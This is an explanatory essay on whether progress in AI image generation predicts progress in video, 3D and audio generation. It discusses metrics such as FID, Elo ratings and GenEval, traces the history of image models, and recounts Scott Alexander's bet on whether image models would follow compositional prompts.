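# Does progress in one kind of generative AI predict progress in another?

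## What it means to forecast one modality from another

Generative AI systems train on large collections of existing examples to produce new text, images, video, 3D models or sound. Researchers call each of these kinds of data a modality. The best-known progress has been in images, which went from small blurred faces to near-photographs in about a decade. People often infer that because images became good within a few years, video or 3D models will too. David Ding, one of the makers of the music generator Udio, made this kind of forecast in *Generated video with music, sound effects, and dialogue*. He expected generated video and soundtracks to approach Hollywood productions in raw quality "before long", just as image models had come to match high-end photographs.

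Ding's forecast uses the record of image generation, the source modality, to form an expectation about video with sound, the target modality.

### Rate, lag and level

"Video will follow images" can mean that both improve equally fast over the same years (a claim about rate), that video reaches every milestone a fixed time after images did (lag), or that video will be as good as images by some date (level). The invented numbers below show how much these claims differ. Each score is the percentage of outputs that a panel of viewers accepts, and the three video rows show different ways video might develop.

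| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 30 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 90 |
| Video, same rate only | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 | 65 |
| Video, fixed lag only | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Video, same level only | 0 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

In the same-rate case, video gains as many points as images in every interval but stays 25 points behind. It reaches 60 two years after images and has not reached 85 by the end of the table, so no fixed delay describes it. In the fixed-lag case, video repeats the scores that images had four years earlier, but its rate in any given year differs from that of images. Between years 6 and 8, video gains 20 points while images gain 5, and it finishes 30 points behind. In the same-level case, video and images reach 90 together, although video was four years behind at a score of 30 and two years behind at 60.

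In year 4, a forecaster would see a video score of 30 or 35 in every case and could not tell from that score whether video would end at 60 or 90.

If both curves were straight lines, an equal rate of improvement would imply a fixed lag, which may be why people infer one from the other. But measures of quality rarely stay linear for long, since many have a ceiling.

### Why one recipe serves many kinds of data

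The inference from images to video is more than a loose analogy, because the same two families of generator work in most modalities.

To train an image diffusion model, engineers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture and adjust a neural network until it can estimate that noise from the noisy picture. They repeat this with many pictures and noise levels. To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and subtracts part of the noise it estimates. A text prompt guides every step, because the network has also learned which captions go with which pictures. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen image generators, ten of which took 50 steps, while versions compressed for speed took one to four.

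To build an autoregressive model, engineers split data into small pieces (tokens), put them in order, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. A text generator of this type adds a word or part of a word at a time, and an image generator can add patches of a picture in the same way. Commercial video generators include both diffusion and autoregressive models. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling use diffusion, while xAI's Grok Imagine is autoregressive.

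Both methods need a lot of computation on raw data. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and ten seconds of video at that size and 24 frames a second consists of about 189 million. Developers usually train an encoder network to compress the data into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder to turn that grid back into an image or clip. The compressed form is the latent space. A latent grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each would hold 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as the original image. The generator runs only on the small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

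Diffusion and autoregression both work on numbers, regardless of what the numbers represent. Diffusion needs an array that noise can be added to, and autoregression needs pieces in an order. A video is a stack of pixel grids. A shape can be a grid of small cubes, each full or empty, or a list of points in space. Sound is a series of air-pressure values, or a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment. An improvement to either method, such as a better way of removing noise, can therefore help in several modalities at once. Developers sometimes also reuse a network trained on one modality to build a model for another. Jiang and colleagues describe how developers built early video generators such as AnimateDiff and LaVie by starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, and adding a layer that learned how one frame leads to the next.

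This is a good reason to expect some resemblance between modalities, but it doesn't settle which resemblance, because the recipe leaves out the data, the computing power and the difficulty of the task. For example, MIT Technology Review's *What's next for generative video* (2024) reported that video tools of that time produced only a few seconds because they could not keep people and objects consistent from frame to frame. A single image does not have this problem. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data or computation grow. They let researchers compare modalities more exactly, but they describe error rather than what a viewer would accept.

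### Measuring images by their statistics

Any claim about rate, lag or level needs a measure, and the common measures differ considerably in which claims they can support.

Academic work on images has long relied on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, an older network built to recognise objects, which turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. They then compare the two sets of features:

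$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which measures how they vary together. The letter $r$ stands for real images and $g$ for generated ones. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and zero means the averages and covariances are the same for real and generated images.

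FID, the standard test of image generators, is no longer informative for the best models. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used it to compare images with the training photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Lower scores are better, and real photographs from ImageNet's separate validation set scored 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, and one that Yang and colleagues trained directly on the FID formula reached 0.72. People can still tell generated images from real ones, so the score must be missing something that viewers notice. A likely cause, described in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), is that networks trained to recognise objects, like the one FID uses, also learn to disregard texture and sharpness. The score also depends on the number of images used,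 and according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), this can change which of two models looks better.

FID values cannot be compared across modalities. A score for video or sound needs a network that processes video or sound, and its distances will have their own scale. Even for the same images, Yang and colleagues found that distances from two feature networks can differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore divided each distance by the distance that real validation images get in the same feature space, so that 1 means as close as real photographs. Their improved generator scored 1.89, averaged over six networks. This ratio has a fixed reference point, and someone could build a similar one for video, but the result would still depend on the choice of networks.

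### Why 100 Elo points in video are not 100 points in images

Preference Elo puts people in the place of the feature network. A voter sees two outputs made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks the better one. From many such votes a statistical model assigns each generator a rating $R$, with

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Jiang and colleagues calculate that a model rated 1200 should beat a model rated 1100 with probability $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or about 0.64. *ArtifactArena* (2026) notes that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

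The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 to every model's rating changes no predicted result. The zero point is therefore a convention, and so is the size of a point. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a rating as the fitted strength times a chosen scale, plus a chosen initial rating. On the video leaderboard of Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, Google's Veo 3 is rated 1451 in one column and 1135 in the next because the columns use different rating methods.

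Models in each modality are rated in a separate pool. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets the video generator Kling 3.0 at 1000 and rates silent clips separately from clips with sound. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets a different model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. Voters never choose between a video and an image, so no data connect the two scales. In February 2026 the top-rated text-to-image model on the voting site Arena had 1248 points, according to the copy of its rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). The top-rated text-to-video model had 1381 on the list that Arena (2026) published on 6 March, but the 133-point difference does not mean that video was ahead.

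Equal rating gains also do not mean equal progress. Suppose the best video model and the best image model each improve by 100 points over their predecessors. On a common 400-point scale, each new model should win 64% of votes against the old one in its own pool. This would be true even if voters preferred the new video model because people's faces no longer change when they turn around, and the new image model because its lighting is slightly nicer.

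Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they can become less able to distinguish between models. When two models both handle a prompt well, votes move towards an even split. Artificial Analysis therefore retires image prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance, and it refreshes the set every month. This keeps the ranking useful but makes it hard to treat a long series of ratings as a record of quality, because the prompts change along with the models.

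### Success rates, length and price

Tests of prompt-following give a percentage score. GenEval, a widely used test for images, uses an automatic object detector to check whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt, in the right number, colour and position. Its evaluation set has 553 prompts, according to *Image Diffusion Preview with Consistency Solver* (2025). Scores on GenEval are close to the ceiling. *EPIC* (2026) reports 90.0% for its method of improving prompt-following and treats the test as secondary because it is "substantially saturated". On review, the language model GPT-5.5 accepted some of the images that the detector had failed, so detector errors probably account for part of the missing 10%.

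The same success rate can reflect tasks of different difficulty in different modalities. The prompt "five cars on the street" requires one correct picture from an image generator, but five cars in every frame from a video generator. If each of 240 frames had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole clip would have about a 9% chance ($0.99^{240}$). Real frames are far from independent, so the actual drop is smaller, but a 90% success rate in video could still be a much larger achievement than 90% in images. A fair comparison would need matched prompts and a judge with a similar error rate in both modalities.

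Output length is a suitable measure for video, speech and music. All ten text-to-video models that Jiang and colleagues listed in 2024 made clips of 2 to 2.5 seconds, and Artificial Analysis now tests at 10 seconds by default. Length has no natural ceiling, and a developer can easily increase it by letting very little happen, so it is only worth tracking together with a minimum quality. A more serious problem for forecasts based on images is that a still image has no duration, so the image record contains no trend in length to carry over. Time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, are one attempt at a unit that more domains can share.

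Price per unit measures what an output costs the buyer. Artificial Analysis reports video prices per minute and image prices per thousand images. No particular number of images is equivalent to a minute of video, so the price levels are not comparable. Rates of decline are comparable, at least in principle, because a 50% fall in a year does not depend on the unit of output, but the comparison holds only if quality stays constant. Providers can lower a price by serving a reduced version of a model, which is one of the things Artificial Analysis looks for when it labels an offering "Modified". Prices do not saturate as test scores do, but they cannot stay below the cost of running the model for long.

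### What makes a forecast checkable

Ding's forecast has a direction and an analogy but no date, and readers could disagree for years about whether a clip "approaches" Hollywood. A forecast that others can check needs an observable milestone, a date, a probability, and a rule for who decides and how. Here is an invented example: "By 31 December 2028, with probability 40%, viewers in a blind test of 200 pairs of one-minute clips with sound will pick out the generated clip less than 60% of the time." The rule would also have to specify who chooses the prompts and whether the developer may submit the best of many attempts or only the first, because picking the best of several can make an unreliable generator look good.

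Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the drawbacks of such precision in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers directed and revised. The report concerns general AI rather than generated media, but the point applies here too. A concrete criterion has to be narrower than the idea behind it, which makes it easier to meet. A forecast about one-minute clips can come true while the broader claim about Hollywood remains open. They also observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a milestone based on a current benchmark may be uninformative by the forecast date.

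Stating a probability lets others score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions should be wrong about three times in ten.

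A forecast from another modality is useful only where it is more accurate than a forecast from the modality's own past. Even a run of good scores for forecasts of video from images would not show that the image record helped, because someone who looked only at video's past might have predicted the same dates.

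## Images: the record most forecasts start from

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal trained two neural networks against each other. The generator, $G$, turned a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator, $D$, took a picture $x$ and estimated the probability that it was real. Training adjusted the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

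$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real pictures, and the second when it rejects generated ones. This adversarial training first produced grey faces and small objects, a few dozen pixels wide. The method was also fragile. If the discriminator became too accurate, the generator stopped learning, and a generator could end up producing only a handful of pictures that the discriminator accepted.

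### From adversarial networks to multimodal language models

For several years researchers mainly scaled up adversarial training and cleaned its data. BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan built at DeepMind in 2018, had two to four times as many parameters as earlier networks and used eight times as many images per training step. It could draw any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. StyleGAN, from Nvidia in the same year, learned from 70,000 aligned, high-quality portraits and produced convincing faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. So in 2018 generated images of one narrow subject, faces, were already close to photographs, while scenes with several objects were still incoherent.

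Diffusion trains a network to estimate known noise, without an opponent. This makes training an ordinary regression problem and much more stable. Ho, Jain and Abbeel made the method work well in 2020. A year later, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, by Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI, presented ADM, a model that scored better than BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). ADM needed many passes through the network for each picture, while a GAN needs one.

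Text conditioning came in at about the same time. OpenAI's first DALL·E (January 2021) was an autoregressive model that drew from a written description rather than a category label. Diffusion models later gained a simple way to follow the description more closely, classifier-free guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

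$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the estimated noise and $w$ is a chosen weight. A weight above 1 pushes the picture towards the prompt but usually reduces variety.

A December 2021 paper by Rombach and colleagues moved diffusion into a latent space. This reduced the computation enough for Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, to run on a home graphics card. Peebles and Xie then built DiT, which replaced the convolutional network inside the diffusion model with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. DiT treats the latent grid as a sequence of patches.

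The most recent change put image generation inside large language models. Before 2025, chatbots produced pictures by writing a prompt and passing it to a separate diffusion model. According to the newsletter One Useful Thing, OpenAI and Google changed this in spring 2025 with language models that generate the picture themselves, autoregressively. Users could then ask for a specific correction and keep the rest of the picture. OpenAI's latest version has a setting for how much the model plans a scene before drawing it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

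HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* found multimodal language models better overall than dedicated image generators. Architecture alone may not explain their advantage, because DeepSeek's Janus Pro, which also combines language and images in one model, did poorly in the same evaluation.

### FID on one benchmark

ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels has been a fixed test for most of this history. Dhariwal and Nichol reported the BigGAN and ADM values below, and Rombach and colleagues reported the latent diffusion value. The rest come from the comparison in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026).

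| Generator | First posted | What changed | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | Larger adversarial training | 6.95 |
| ADM, with guidance and upsampling | 2021 | Diffusion on pixels | 3.94 |
| LDM-4, with guidance | 2021 | Diffusion in a latent space | 3.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 2022 | Transformer backbone | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 2024 | Internal features matched to a pretrained vision network | 1.42 |
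| GenFirst | 2026 | Encoder and generator trained together | 0.97 |
| iMF-XL/2 with FD-loss | 2026 | Trained directly on the FID formula | 0.72 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because scores changed by up to 0.1 when Yang and colleagues re-ran several of the recent generators in a single pipeline.

FID fell by 4.68 points in the four years between BigGAN and DiT, but by only 1.30 in the next four (leaving out the model trained on the metric). The decline had to slow because the score cannot go below zero. Proportionally, the slowdown is slight. The score fell to a third of its value in the first four years and to somewhat under half in the second four. But the proportional trend is also misleading, because the best scores since 2024 have been below the 1.68 of real validation photographs, and there is no reason to expect viewers to notice a further fall.

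Yang and colleagues tested this by training copies of one generator, which had an FID of 3.31, to match real images in different feature networks. The copy trained on Inception, the network that FID uses, improved to an FID of 0.81. The copy trained on SigLIP, a modern network, got a much worse FID of 7.71, yet its average distance from real images over six networks fell by more than half, and the objects in its pictures had better structure. When asked to choose between generated and real pictures, people chose the validation photographs more often than the images from even the strongest generator in the study, although most of the recent models in the table have a better FID than those photographs.

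### What voters have seen since 2022

Blind votes show no such flattening. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated 165 models on one scale in September 2026, with releases going back to 2022. The highest-rated model available at each September was:

| September | Best model | Rating | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 542 | |
| 2023 | DALL·E 3 | 776 | 234 |
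| 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro] | 890 | 114 |
| 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | 1028 | 138 |
| 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 167 |

A gap of 653 points means the newest model should win about 98% of votes against DALL·E 2. The comparison with Midjourney v6, from December 2023, is more informative because that model could already make pictures that pass for photographs. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported at the time that it ranked first when Artificial Analysis opened the board. It now ranks 115th and should lose about 86% of votes to the leader, so people evidently still found reasons to prefer newer models after images became photorealistic.

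The largest single rise in the top rating after 2023 came in April 2025, when GPT Image 1, OpenAI's first multimodal generator on the leaderboard, scored 95 points above the best model of the previous December. Janus Pro, which is also multimodal, is rated 532, slightly below DALL·E 2.

These ratings are comparable only within one copy of the leaderboard. An earlier copy of the *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated GPT Image 2 at 1339, but the September copy rates it at 1171 because the scale changed. The size of a gain also depends on who votes and what they vote on. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) claimed a 79-point gain over the previous version on Arena's overall board. The same two models are 57 points apart in Arena's art category and 45 apart on Artificial Analysis.

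The most recent standings also come from the art category. On 29 November, Arena (2026) scored GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 1422, its successor GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (at a medium quality setting) at 1418, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare at 1391 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 at 1376. A four-point lead is practically a tie, so OpenAI's November release brought no visible gain with these voters. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) instead advertised 50% faster image generation, more precise editing and short animations. Some of the progress in images is now in areas like these, which votes on single pictures don't measure.

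### What still fails

Whether the best generators have caught up with photography depends on the test. Everypixel, which runs its own image-generation service, had 13 production professionals compare leading models with photographs. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reported that GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage head to head. This is compatible with the ImageNet result because Yang and colleagues tested research models that generate images from a category label, while Everypixel's professionals judged a commercial product on commercial briefs.

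Old failures such as mangled hands and gibberish lettering have become less common, but image models still don't reliably follow a full list of instructions. *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026) describes a test in which Linearity, a design-software company, ran four prompts through five current models on 4 December and kept the first result each time. One prompt asked for a festival poster with two exact lines of text. Two models spelled every character correctly, but the other three produced posters with no words. Another prompt asked for a plain matte black bottle, but one model added a glossy metal cap and another added a leather strap. One run per prompt is weak evidence, and Linearity has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a tool in which designers add the text themselves. Still, leaving out the headline is an obvious error, and one of the models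 that did so, GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, had ranked second on Arena's art list five days earlier.

### Why images moved so fast

Image generation's largest advantage was probably the data that already existed. People had spent some twenty-five years putting pictures on web pages, often with a short written description for search engines and blind readers. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with their descriptions, 2.3 billion of them in English. Its volunteers started from about 50 billion pairs in a public crawl of the web. They scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a text matches a picture, and discarded about 90%. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. LAION-5B was about 4,600 times as large, and its descriptions covered far more categories. Stability AI and its academic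 partners trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

Developers could make that jump only once. Part of the rapid progress after 2021 came from using up an accumulated stock, so a forecaster who treats that pace as steady will overestimate progress in a modality without such a stock.

Computation grew too. The model card of the first Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or 17 years on a single chip. Peebles and Xie trained twelve versions of DiT and found a correlation of −0.93 between the computation in one pass and the FID. More computation therefore bought better images quite predictably, at least over that range. Higher spending on each finished picture seems to explain little of the progress since 2022. The top model on Artificial Analysis costs $211 per thousand images, against $20 for DALL·E 2, but the best model at $40 or less is only 47 points behind it. (Price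 is a rough stand-in for computation, since it includes the provider's margin.)

Some comparisons isolate the contribution of algorithms. SiT-XL/2, a close relative of DiT, scores an FID of 2.06. A network of the same size trained with the REPA method reaches 1.42 in the same number of steps. Xu and Wang later compressed such a model so that it generates an image in three passes, with an FID of 1.11. By their figures, each pass takes about 120 billion operations, so an image that took SiT 500 passes and roughly 59 trillion operations now takes 0.36 trillion. That is a 165-fold reduction in the compute used for generation, excluding the compute used to train the larger model first.

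In Yang and colleagues' results, changing the final stage of training improved an image generator's score more than making it eight times as large. The score is the average distance over six feature networks, and real photographs score 1. A generator with 118 million parameters scored 13.70, and a version eight times as large scored 6.87. Changing only the final stage of the smaller one's training brought its score to 3.50. That stage used three of the six networks, so the score overstates the improvement, but in a shorter run of the same method the distance also fell by more than half on CLIP, which played no part in the training.

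However, gains credited to better algorithms can come partly from more data. REPA, for example, aligns the generator's internal features with those of a vision network that someone else trained on other pictures, so it benefits indirectly from those pictures. When Xu and Wang left such features out of their method altogether, FID stayed above 8. Gains can also come from the rest of a model's design and training rather than from the new method. The text-to-image model in *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) scored 0.89 on the prompt-following test GenEval and beat two much larger models, SD3 and FLUX.1-dev. But it beat a baseline with the same size and training recipe by only 0.01, so nearly all of its lead over the larger models came from something other than the paper's new method.

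None of these experiments shows how much each cause contributed. Some use only ImageNet's pictures, and others change the data and the method together, so they cannot isolate the contribution of LAION-5B. The effect of each cause also depends on the others. For example, five billion captioned pictures would have been of little use to a 2014 network that was unstable on a few thousand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many groups can modify it without paying for the original training. In Xu and Wang's comparison, 16 of 24 entries use the encoder that Rombach and colleagues released with latent diffusion, and Xu and Wang also began from published weights. Open models trail the best closed ones, but not by much. Li and Moore (2026), who work for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The State of Generative Media 2026* that open models had closed the quality gap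 faster than anyone expected in 2025. Artificial Analysis' ratings still show a gap. The best open model on its September 2026 board, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, scored 1035, about where the best closed model stood a year earlier. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that it has 7 billion parameters and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on a 2020 graphics card.

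The remaining cause is that users can easily pick out the good pictures. A person can judge a picture in about a second and discard a bad one, and image services commonly offered four at once. If 30% of pictures are acceptable, the chance of at least one good picture in four is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. Image generators were therefore useful early, while still unreliable, which brought in customers and money. Developers could also easily learn which pictures people kept. By November 2026 OpenAI's users alone were making 4 billion images a week. Selection also makes progress look faster than it was, since the pictures people shared in 2022 were the ones that had worked.

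### How the start date changes the forecast

One Useful Thing gave successive versions of Midjourney the same prompt, "otter on a plane using wifi", and kept the best of the first four pictures. At the start of 2022 the result was melted fur. By the end of that year it was a recognisable otter with too many fingers. The 2023 otter was photorealistic but had a strange keyboard, and by 2025 the photorealism was excellent. One person's judgment of one prompt is a crude measure, but it gives two dates for a milestone most people would recognise.

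Suppose the first generators in some other modality appeared in 2024, and a forecaster expects that modality to take as long to develop as images did. The forecast depends almost entirely on which date the forecaster uses as the start of image generation.

| Counting images from | Years to photorealism (2023) | Years to excellent photorealism (2025) | Forecast for the new modality |
|---|---|---|---|
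| 2014, first adversarial networks | 9 | 11 | 2033 to 2035 |
| 2021, first DALL·E | 2 | 4 | 2026 to 2028 |
| 2022, first otter | 1 | 3 | 2025 to 2027 |

With FID, the bias can go the other way, and a later start date can make progress in images look slower because the score was already close to zero. There is no value for 2014, because researchers only introduced FID in 2017. From BigGAN in 2018 to GenFirst in 2026, it fell by 0.75 points a year. The rate is 0.59 when counted from 2021 and 0.33 when counted from 2022. The halving times for the same three periods are 2.8, 2.5 and 3.3 years, which differ much less. Some of the sensitivity to the start date therefore comes from fitting a straight line to a score that must level off as it approaches zero.

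Short stretches of voters' ratings are just as misleading. On Artificial Analysis' September 2026 scale, the best rating rose by 326 points between December 2022 and December 2023, by 41 the next year and by 190 the year after. Extending the 2023 pace would have given a rating of 1200 by the end of 2024, but the best model then had 915, and 21 months later the leader was still at 1195. Extending the 2024 pace would have given 956 at the end of 2025, but the actual rating was 1105. The 2023 rise is probably overstated, because the board leaves out Midjourney's versions 4 and 5, which were among the best models of their time.

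A forecast that counts image progress from 2014 includes years that researchers spent inventing methods a newer modality can simply adopt, so it should give too late a date. Counting from 2022 assumes that the newer modality already has what images had by then: billions of captioned examples, a good way to compress them and a working recipe for text conditioning. It is more sensible to start from the year when images were at the newer modality's current stage of development than from the year when the public first noticed image generation. That year is hard to identify because a modality can be further along in some respects than in others. One with a working diffusion recipe but only a few hundred thousand examples would match images in 2022 by its methods and be closer to images in 2014 by its data.

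## A three-year bet on whether image models would follow complex prompts

Progress can also be uneven within one modality. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL·E 2 made attractive, detailed pictures but often got wrong who was holding or wearing what. Scott Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. He wrote in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that most of the shapes and colours appeared but the model did not capture how the words related to each other. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine the objects, attributes and relations in a prompt correctly.

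Texture is probably easier to learn because nearly every training picture contains examples of it, and fur looks much the same wherever the fox is. There are far more combinations to learn. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses only 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and 6 counts, yet its template allows more than 100 million prompts with two kinds of object. Most of those scenes have probably never appeared in any picture. Training may also give little weight to wrong combinations, because a bell on a llama's neck instead of its tail changes only a small patch of the image and so adds little to the error that a diffusion model learns to reduce.

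### The terms

Alexander expected such failures to disappear within months, perhaps with a slightly better language model. A reader called Vitor thought that a real solution would need an internal model of the world and might be as hard as human-level AI. They bet $100 on five scenes:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
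- Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had at least one image that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Robots could replace the people in the prompts, because some models would not generate images of people.

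Taking the best of ten images makes the bet much easier to win than it sounds. If images succeed independently, a model that gets one image in ten right would pass a given prompt 65% of the time ($1-0.9^{10}$) and win the bet 77% of the time. If only the first image counted, the same model would win less than 1% of the time. As a commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a success rate of 6% (three images out of fifty) could be enough.

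### Three years of judging

| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Independent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | | 0 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander first claimed victory after three months. By his count, Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts, with robots in place of people. Google's Parti had passed two and got a third right only in the eleventh image.

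Many readers disagreed. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, then showed Imagen's pictures to ten raters and reported that only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. In a separate exercise, raters described the pictures without seeing the prompts, and nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This check is useful because people who know what a picture should contain can easily convince themselves they see it. Alexander withdrew his claim.

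In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. DALL·E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two, but never the llama, raven or astronaut. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. Surge AI did not say whether the Midjourney model it tested was version 6, the early leader in blind votes on image quality.

DALL·E 3 produced 11 correct images, a success rate of 22%. If every prompt had that same rate, the model would have met the bet's terms more than 99% of the time. It fell short because its successes were concentrated on two prompts, and the other three each required a small object in an unusual place. An average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to when a model will manage the hardest tasks.

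In December 2024 Alexander judged that Imagen 3 had got three of the five scenes right. The llama now had its bell, but the raven scene was not in stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. He could not reach Edwin Chen of Surge AI to confirm the result, so he let the bet run. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed, although he accepted the basketball as red only because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

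The result depended heavily on the judge. Image models passed in September 2022 by Alexander's reading, but under Surge AI's stricter one they still had not passed 16 months later.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win during 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. The site shows a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters, but the answer was no. Metaculus gives no date for the 90%, and Alexander put the probability on prediction markets at 62%. These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Forecasters had to predict a strict judge's decisions as well as the models' progress, and they had already seen that judge reject a claim of victory. Their forecasts for 2023 were too optimistic, even though Vitor's three-year forecast was too pessimistic. Surge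 AI did better in January 2024, when it judged that both models had failed but remained confident that Alexander would win by 2025.

### What changed in the models

Poor captions were one cause of the early failures. The captions people write on the web usually leave out where things are, how many there are and their colour or size (shreyansh26, 2024, *Paper Summary #12*). A model can't learn what "on its tail" means from a photograph captioned "our llama". Betker, Goh and colleagues suggested in the DALL·E 3 paper, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, that poor captions caused models to ignore words or confuse their meaning. They trained a separate network to describe pictures in detail and then trained the image generator on those descriptions, which substantially improved prompt-following.

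Other developers adopted the method. To produce training examples for such a captioner, *CogView3* (2024) used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to generate questions and answers about pictures. Training the image generator on long captions created a new mismatch, because users type short prompts. *CogView3* therefore used a language model to expand each user's prompt before the image generator received it.

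Captioning details also mattered. *i1* (2026) reports better results from five generated captions per picture, especially when pictures are scarce, so better text can partly make up for a shortage of images. In the same work, pictures were cropped before they were captioned. Otherwise a caption may mention an object that has been cropped out, and the generator trains on words that match nothing in the picture.

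A second change was in the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. DALL·E 2 used CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. That task seldom requires attention to grammar. If only one picture in a batch contains both a fox and lipstick, CLIP can find it from those two words without working out who is wearing the lipstick. Imagen instead used an encoder from T5, a language model trained on text alone. This brought no obvious leap on Alexander's prompts. When Surge AI asked 20 raters to compare the two models, they preferred Imagen on three and DALL·E 2 on two.

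A better connection between text and image can still help a much stronger model. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a new form of text conditioning that raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Image from 80.0 to 87.7 on prompts with several relations, under the same automatic judge.

The last change was the move to language models that generate pictures themselves, such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o almost certainly differed from DALL·E 3 in data and size too, so this change may not explain all five of its successes.

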